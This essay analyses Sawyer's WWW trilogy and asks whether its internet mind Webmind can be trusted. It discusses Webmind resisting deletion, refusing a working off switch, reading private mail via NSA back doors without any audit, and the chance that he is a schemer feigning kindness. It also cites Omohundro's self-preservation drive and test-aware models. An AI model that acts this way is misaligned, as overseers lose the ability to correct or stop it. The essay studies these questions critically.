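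The comparison with raising a child is also weaker than it looks. A kind upbringing builds on a child's inherited capacity for attachment and shame, and nobody knows whether Webmind has anything similar. The Decters supply very little of his education, because they type a few dozen words a minute while he reads whole libraries. SciFiNow describes him as a baby with the "body" of a superman, who has access to all human knowledge but lacks the ethical programming to use it correctly.

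Webmind's early behaviour is hard to interpret. For Caitlin's sixteenth birthday he finds an old student newspaper article that no search engine had indexed, because it existed online only as a scanned picture. In it, a reporter asks her father, Malcolm, whether winning a physics award was the greatest moment of his life, and he answers that the greatest was his daughter's birth. Malcolm has never told Caitlin that he loves her, and she cries as she reads it. The present is lovely, but it also shows that Webmind, the day after he met her parents, can find the words most likely to win over the girl who protects him.

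Later in *Watch*, according to Shelf Reflections, Webmind watches strangers goad a girl into suicide and doesn't try to intervene. Caitlin urges him to step in when people harm themselves, so he has a teacher who will correct him. But because he has such reach, the mistakes he makes while still learning harm other people.

### A mind that did not evolve

Sawyer himself makes a different argument. In Nick DiChario's *Philosophy Now* interview (2010), he traces most human nastiness to natural selection, which rewarded our ancestors for outcompeting others. A machine that becomes self-aware spontaneously "doesn't have that Darwinian engine driving it", he says, and so might be capable of real altruism. Webmind makes the same claim for himself in the closing pages of *Watch*, in a passage Alex Hutchinson quotes in *The Walrus* (2011).

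But natural selection also produced much of human kindness. At the start of chapter 4, Webmind himself explains how shared genes shape loyalty. By his account, a person will instinctively favour five relatives who each share a thirty-second of the person's genes over one who shares an eighth, because 5/32 is more than 4/32. A mind without this history may lack whatever makes parents love their children, as well as the urge to conquer.

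A second objection is that some dangerous drives can arise without evolution. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running, protect its goal from change and acquire resources, since these help it succeed. His example is a robot built only to play chess. It can't win games if somebody turns it off, so it will resist being turned off unless its designers take great care.

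The Lifeboat Foundation, a Nevada charity with Sawyer on two of its advisory boards, took the opposite view. Hutchinson reports that a Lifeboat analysis lists self-preservation, along with aggression and jealousy, among the traits an AI would not have unless somebody programmed them in. The events of *Watch* fit Omohundro's view better. Webmind wants to see pictures, then to get into Caitlin's locked email, then to hold many links at once, and when WATCH tries to delete him, he fights back. All of this is compatible with a friendly character, but a mind with quite different goals would have wanted much the same things.

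High intelligence does not settle whether Webmind should be trusted, either. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. In an example from the Lifeboat Foundation, a computer given the harmless goal of eradicating malaria reasons correctly that eliminating all mammals would achieve it, and eliminates them.

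Logos con carne sees a link between intelligence and morality in the trilogy, agrees with it, and concludes that a superintelligence probably isn't an enemy. In *Wonder*, Barbara's "moral arrow" supports this view. *Wonder a work of moral complexity* (2011), a blog review, describes the arrow as people steadily widening the circle of beings whose interests count, from men of other races to women, gay people, animals and now a machine. Steelbookshelf's blog review of *Wonder* (2012) doubts that morality has improved so steadily, given how much brutality remains. Even if it has, the improvement took centuries of argument and suffering among people who had to live together, and Webmind has existed for a few weeks.

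Bostrom's thesis doesn't support Hume either, because it gives no reason to expect a brilliant mind to be cruel. Sawyer's argument does show that a friendly machine is possible, which is all he claims with the word "might". But the Decters need to know whether Webmind is friendly.

### Mutual gain

Barbara's field, game theory, supplies another argument. In a zero-sum game, such as poker, whatever one player wins the others lose, while in a non-zero-sum game, such as trade, both sides can gain. Robinson (2014), in *Games, Minds, and Sci-Fi*, finds both ideas in Sawyer's fiction. The villain of Sawyer's earlier Neanderthal Parallax trilogy is also a game theorist, but treats social life as zero-sum and concludes that the cooperative Neanderthals must be wiped out. Robinson says Barbara has a more humane view of what the theory teaches.

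Webmind takes her side when he addresses the United Nations in *Wonder*. Humanity grew up in a world where food or land that one person had was unavailable to others, while he grew up among data, which a million people can have at once. Logos con carne points out that he also needs people, because they keep his infrastructure running and their creativity, which he lacks, is the one thing he finds truly interesting.

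This is a better argument than the one from his origins, because it gives him a reason to want humanity to flourish whatever his character. But the machines that hold the data use electricity and land, which are as scarce for him as for anyone. His need for people could also end if he ever had machines to do the repairs.

Both sides can prefer peace and still fight. Some illustrative numbers, which are not Sawyer's, show how. Suppose that peace is worth 3 to each side. If one side attacks while the other waits, the attacker gets 2 and the victim 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. Peace is the best result for everybody. Now let p be the chance, in Webmind's estimation, that humans will wait. For him, waiting is worth 3p, while attacking is worth

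2p + 1 × (1 − p) = p + 1.

Waiting is better only if p is above one half. Humans face the same calculation about Webmind. After WATCH's attempt to wipe him out, Webmind has good reason to lower his estimate of p, and after the spam flood WATCH has reason to lower its own, so they could fight a war that neither wants.

Robinson briefly mentions a stronger basis for trust when he says that Webmind develops a "Kantian ethical system". Immanuel Kant, whom Sawyer names as his biggest philosophical influence, held that people must never be treated merely as means. A mind that believed this would keep treating people well after it stopped needing them, but outsiders could rely on that only if they found out that Webmind believed it.

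### The end of spam

Webmind removes all spam from the internet, as Caitlin's proof of his good intentions, and announces himself to the world. Communications of the ACM's *Future Tense* printed a version of the announcement as a letter to Bill Joy, a computing pioneer known for warning against advanced technology. The letter has the fictional date of 11 October 2012, six days after Caitlin told her parents. Webmind writes in it that he has contacted 100 million randomly chosen addresses, in 3,955 versions and 30 languages, and calls the end of spam the first of many kindnesses. Logos con carne notes that Webmind sees the irony of abolishing junk mail and then sending a mass mailing.

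It is a popular thing to do, but a scheming mind would also see the advantage of being popular. Suppose, for illustration, that a friendly Webmind would remove spam with probability 0.9 and a scheming one with probability 0.8, since the schemer needs goodwill and time. Somebody who starts out undecided, at 50%, should update by Bayes' rule:

P(friendly, given no spam) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.53.

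Ridding the world of spam has raised this person's confidence in Webmind by three percentage points. Reaching 95% would take about 25 such favours if each one were independent evidence, but a schemer that had decided to look kind would do all of them.

Developers of real AI systems have a similar difficulty, because good behaviour in a test is a poorer guide to behaviour elsewhere if the system suspects it is being tested. Some models voice this suspicion during tests, though that isn't evidence of scheming, since an honest model might notice the clues too. The same problem arises with Webmind whether or not it suspects a test, because it removes the spam to impress an audience.

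Better evidence would be an act that a friend would be fairly willing to do and a schemer would hate, which might include handing people a working off switch. If a friend had a 0.6 probability of doing this and a schemer 0.05, it would raise the undecided observer's confidence that Webmind is a friend from 50% to about 92%. Webmind does the opposite. He does tell everyone in his letter that he consists of packets that never expire, but he adds that hackers won't be able to sweep them away because he already has protection in place. This is understandable in someone with enemies, but it means that people have to take him on trust.

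Webmind's later good deeds are stronger evidence that he can be trusted than his eliminating spam. He has less to gain from pretending to be kind as he becomes more secure, so it is harder to dismiss his curing cancer in *Wonder*, or sparing Hume when he could have killed him, as pretense. But these deeds are evidence only of what Webmind wants now, so they don't address Hume's worry that Webmind's kindness may not last.

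### The two Big Brothers

Webmind can do all this partly because he can break passwords and read private email. Powell's says Caitlin's parents fear that the public will see him as Big Brother, the all-seeing ruler in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In the Communications of the ACM letter, he cheerfully says that very little is hidden from him, thanks to unused computing power around the world and some back doors "borrowed" from the NSA and other agencies. He suggests that secrecy comes from having someone to keep secrets from, and there is nobody else like him.

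He also thinks being watched is good for people. The letter cites a study of office workers who bought coffee on an honour system and paid 2.76 times as much when somebody taped up a picture of eyes. At the end of *Watch*, in a passage that Hutchinson quotes, Webmind goes much further and blames genocide, hate crimes and child abuse on a lack of observation.

The trilogy contains counterexamples. Plenty of people watched the girl who killed herself, and they were egging her on. In Shanxi, a government that watches its citizens closely ordered the killings. Webmind could fairly answer that outside observers do matter, since Beijing cut the country's connections to stop its own people hearing foreign views of the killings. But people who know they are being watched also become cautious about things they have every right to do, and a dissident like the blogger Sinanthropus has more to fear from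 exposure than an office worker who doesn't pay for coffee.

Some readers don't mind that Webmind watches people, because he also listens to them. Shelf Reflections describes a society where people are connected but lonely, and finds it alluring that a benevolent entity would talk to anyone at any hour. *AE: The Canadian Science Fiction Review*, quoted in *Review Excerpts*, thinks Sawyer urges people to embrace the benefits of a less private world and save their fear for the abuse of technology. Logos con carne compares benign oversight to a parent's care for a child, which is a blessing if the parent is wise and trustworthy.

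But parents answer to courts and neighbours, and their children grow up and leave. An acceptable watcher would need limits on what it may look at and use, and somebody who can check on it and stop it. WATCH does badly by this standard because it works in secret and violates civil liberties, but it does have superiors, and the Secretary of State can order Hume to do nothing rash. Unlike WATCH, Webmind tells the world he exists, but nobody can audit him, vote him out or refuse to let him read their mail. The only safeguard is his own goodness, so his surveillance is acceptable only to someone who already trusts him.

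### How *Wonder* settles the question

Sawyer decides in Webmind's favour. According to *Wonder a work of moral complexity*, Webmind cures cancer, starts work on AIDS and personally advises millions of people. The epilogue jumps ahead billions of years, to when the Sun is about to swell into a red giant. *Logos con carne* recounts that by then humanity has spread to the stars, with other machine minds to help it. Webmind, who can't leave the internet, is the last consciousness on Earth.

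The overthrow of the Chinese government is the least comfortable of Webmind's successes. Shelf Reflections objects that the country has nothing in place to support a sudden democracy, yet its rulers simply give up, and one character remarks that communism was probably doomed anyway. Webmind has also chosen a form of government for more than a billion people without asking them. Readers who favour democracy may be glad of the result, but they might dislike the next choice he makes for everyone.

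The happy ending also can't show that trusting Webmind was wise, because a reckless decision can turn out well. Hutchinson, a former physicist who did nanotechnology research at an NSA laboratory, comes closest to saying this. He complains that Sawyer makes a poor case for Hume's side in the first two books, when nobody has to be a "hyper-militaristic wacko" to find the Pandora protocol compelling. He thinks *Wonder* partly corrects this by showing less pleasant ways Webmind might have developed, and he finishes the trilogy convinced that "it could have gone either way".

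Most reviewers liked the optimism. *Wonder a work of moral complexity* calls Sawyer's hopeful approach rare in science fiction, and the reviewer at Logos con carne read the last chapters in happy tears. The novelist K. A. Bedford, quoted in *Review Excerpts*, was glad to find an AI that doesn't enslave everyone, having seen that story "a million times". Sawyer picked those excerpts for his own site, so they lean towards praise. *"WWW : Wonder" by Robert J Sawyer* (2011), on Mike Finn's Fiction, also recommends all three books but says the optimism needed to accept Webmind's solution for mankind "went a step too far". The reviewer at Steelbookshelf was amused by the book, thinks a real internet mind would be as likely to be malicious as benevolent, and complains of "one-world, United Nations propaganda".

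Other reviewers object more to Sawyer's preaching than to his optimism. Fantasy Literature finds some of the dialogue in *Watch* forced, and SciFiNow describes the way Sawyer presents his own views as "sometimes strenuous". *Posthuman in Waterloo* calls the ending formulaic but the trilogy very readable.

The harshest verdict came from Michel Basilières, who reviewed *Wonder* in the *National Post*. He had previously praised Sawyer's "bold speculations from pure science", as Sawyer (2009) reported in *The National Post on Wake*, but he now complained of a "Pollyanna faith in the benefits of technology" and of opinions that reminded him of "the rankest propaganda". Logos con carne, which quotes both complaints, replies that anti-smoking campaigns are propaganda too, but admits that Sawyer lays it on thick in the third book. The criticism is fair to *Wonder*, where a single mind cures cancer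 and topples a dictatorship within weeks, but less fair to Sawyer, who was more worried about real machines than his novels suggest.

### Sawyer on real machines

In 2000 Sawyer's view was close to Hume's. Responding in the *Globe and Mail* to Bill Joy's warnings, he wrote that thinking computers "pose a real threat to the continued survival of our species". Hutchinson, who quotes the article, says Sawyer concluded that superhuman AI was too dangerous to pursue. This makes Joy a pointed choice to receive Webmind's letter.

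By the time of *Wake* (2009), Sawyer no longer thought such machines could be avoided. Gizmodo's *Computers Smarter Than Humans Are Inevitable This Century, Says Sawyer* reproduces his remarks to the *Ottawa Citizen* that people would inevitably face things brighter than themselves this century and had to start thinking about how to make that work. He admitted he had written his share of hostile computers in earlier books. In the 2010 *Philosophy Now* interview, he said of humanity surviving superintelligence with its dignity intact, "I don't say we will, but we might".

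Sawyer had a practical reason for writing hopeful fiction about a prospect that worried him. Before *Wonder* came out, he told Lightspeed that without a positive blueprint, the negative one becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. In Locus's *Robert J. Sawyer: Mapping the Future* (2011), he called his trilogies utopian and said he wanted them to be "optimistic roadmaps for the future".

Two years after *Wonder*, Sawyer gave the keynote address at a McMaster University conference on science fiction. In *Looking Forward*, Sawyer (2013) recalled the writer Vernor Vinge's prediction that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and said it "still seems reasonable". He was less ready to endorse the idea, which he attributed to "the singularitarians", that the machines would then leave humanity far behind within days or hours. But he told the audience that in this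 century the human race would either go extinct or make itself secure for millennia.
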